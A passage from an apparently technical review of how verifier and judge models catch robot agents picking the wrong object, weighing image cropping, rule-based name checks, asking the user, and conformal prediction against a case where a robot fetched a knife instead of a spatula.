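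Using the probability of "yes" instead of counting verdicts would probably not have helped in the printed case. The VLAW judge answers directly, but the VeGAS verifier writes its reasons first. Once it has written that the requested object is "a knife", the probability of "yes" to "find a Knife" is close to 1. Any uncertainty would have come earlier, when the verifier generated the word "knife".

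### Cropping the picture

Navasardyan and colleagues tried to help judges by removing irrelevant parts of the picture. One model received four frames and the instruction, and drew a box around the area needed to tell whether the attempt had succeeded. The judge then received only that area.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised average balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, nearly 11 points, was in a simulator where the important objects were small compared with the scene.

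Cropping lowered accuracy on bdv2fail by 4 points. It corrected 5 verdicts and made 9 correct ones wrong, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 42% of the time. When Gemma-4-31B both chose the areas and judged them, accuracy fell by 9 points, but when it judged areas that Gemini had chosen, accuracy didn't change.

Cropping may be less useful against wrong objects because it can hide the right one. A close view of the gripper is enough for the judge to see that it has closed on nothing, but to see that the robot moved the wrong item, the judge may also need to see the right item still lying where it was. A box drawn tightly around the knife on the table could cut out the spatula on the counter. Nobody has checked whether this happened in the spoiled verdicts.

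### Comparing names by rule

A different approach divides the judge's work in two. A language model first translates the instruction into a list of acceptable objects, before it sees what the agent proposes. A script then checks whether the object in the action is on the list. If G is the list and x is the object, the rule is:

accept the object if x ∈ G, otherwise reject it

For "flipping tool", the model might list only Spatula from the scene's Knife, ButterKnife, Ladle and Spatula. The script would then reject "find a Knife" every time, however persuasive the policy's rationale. This is a narrower version of having the judge write its success criteria first, and people can read and correct the list.

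The evidence for such rules is mixed. A simple database look-up did better than all four models in Glockner and colleagues' test of swapped words. But hand-written rules missed far more faults than the language models did in Hariharan and colleagues' test of household plans, where most of the faults had nothing to do with an object's name. A name check can therefore add to a judge but not replace it.

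The rule also moves the difficult part into the translation. If the model puts Knife on the list, the script will approve knives. If the list is too short, the script will reject a fish slice that the person would have accepted. Choosing from the scene's object types avoids some problems with synonyms, but a real kitchen has no list of object types, so the robot would need a vision model to name the objects, and a spatula mislabeled "knife" would fail the check.

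A judge needs a looser rule for searching than for picking up an object. Walking to the kitchen counter is useful even if the agent is looking for the wrong object, so it makes sense to check for the right object only when an action names one.

### Asking the user

When several objects could be right, the robot can ask. The question costs the person some time, so it is worth asking only if a wrong guess would cost more. Let p be the probability that the proposed object is right, A the loss from a false acceptance, R the loss from a false rejection and c the cost of a question. If the answer settles the matter, the expected losses are:

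- accept: (1 − p) × A
- reject: p × R
- ask: c

Asking is best when p lies between c/R and 1 − c/A. Suppose a false rejection costs 1 and a question costs 0.2. If wrongly accepting a ladle also costs 1, the robot should ask when it is between 20% and 80% sure. If wrongly accepting a knife costs 19, it should ask at anything from 20% up to about 99%. (If questions are expensive enough, the range disappears and the robot should never ask.)

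The formula needs a trustworthy p, and a language model's own probabilities may be too high or too low. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that corrects for this with labelled examples. Navasardyan and colleagues note that detectors which monitor a policy's internal signals often use it to set their thresholds. For the choice of an object, it could work like this:

1. Collect 99 instructions for which the right object is known.
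2. For each one, record the probability that the model gave to the right object.
3. Take the tenth-lowest of these probabilities as the cut-off.
4. For a new instruction, list every object whose probability reaches the cut-off.

If the new instruction is of the same kind as the 99, the list will include the right object at least 90% of the time. The robot goes ahead if the list has only one entry and asks the person if it has more. With a cut-off of 0.15, if the model gave the spatula 0.5 and the knife 0.3, both would be on the list and the robot would ask which one the person wanted.

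The 90% is an average over all instructions, and "flipping tool" could be among the other 10%. If the model gave the knife 0.95 and the spatula 0.02, the list would contain only the knife and the robot wouldn't ask. Like a higher threshold, this method detects when the model is unsure but not when it confidently misreads the instruction.

It can also produce needless questions. If someone asks for "an item that can be used for cutting", both a knife and scissors would be on the list, but the robot should just bring one because either would do.

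### Where the knife could have been stopped

The remedies act at different points between the instruction and the table:

| Point in the task | Remedy | Would it have stopped the knife? |
|---|---|---|
| Before any action | Ask the user | Yes, if the model was unsure what a flipping tool is |
| Before the verdict | Check the name against a list | Yes, if the list had Spatula and not Knife |
| During the verdict | Train on descriptions of use | Probably, if the training covered this kind of tool |
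| After five verdicts | Require a minimum score | Usually, if the verifier wavered; no, if it always misread the phrase |
| After the attempt | Crop the recording | No, because the knife would already be on the table |

The name check looks like the best fit for this error. The policy had already output "find a Knife", so a script could catch the mistake at the first action, before the robot moved. If the script missed it there, it could still catch it at "pick up the Knife". The check works only if the model identifies a flipping tool as a spatula, and nobody has tested the verifier on this without first showing it the knife plan.

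Rejecting the knife might not have been enough to get the spatula, because VeGAS executes the highest-scoring candidate even if every candidate is a knife. The system would also have to discard rejected candidates and ask the policy for new ones. It could give the policy the list at the same time, so that the new plans start from "spatula" instead of "flipping tool". On LangR, the policy did far worse on instructions that described the object than on ones that were only reworded, so a correct name might help the robot more than a stricter judge would.

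A wrong list would then mislead both models, and their agreement would be no evidence that they had the right object. The robot could guard against this by telling the user which object it is about to fetch. Someone who asked for a flipping tool and hears "I'm getting a knife" can correct the mistake before the robot opens the drawer.
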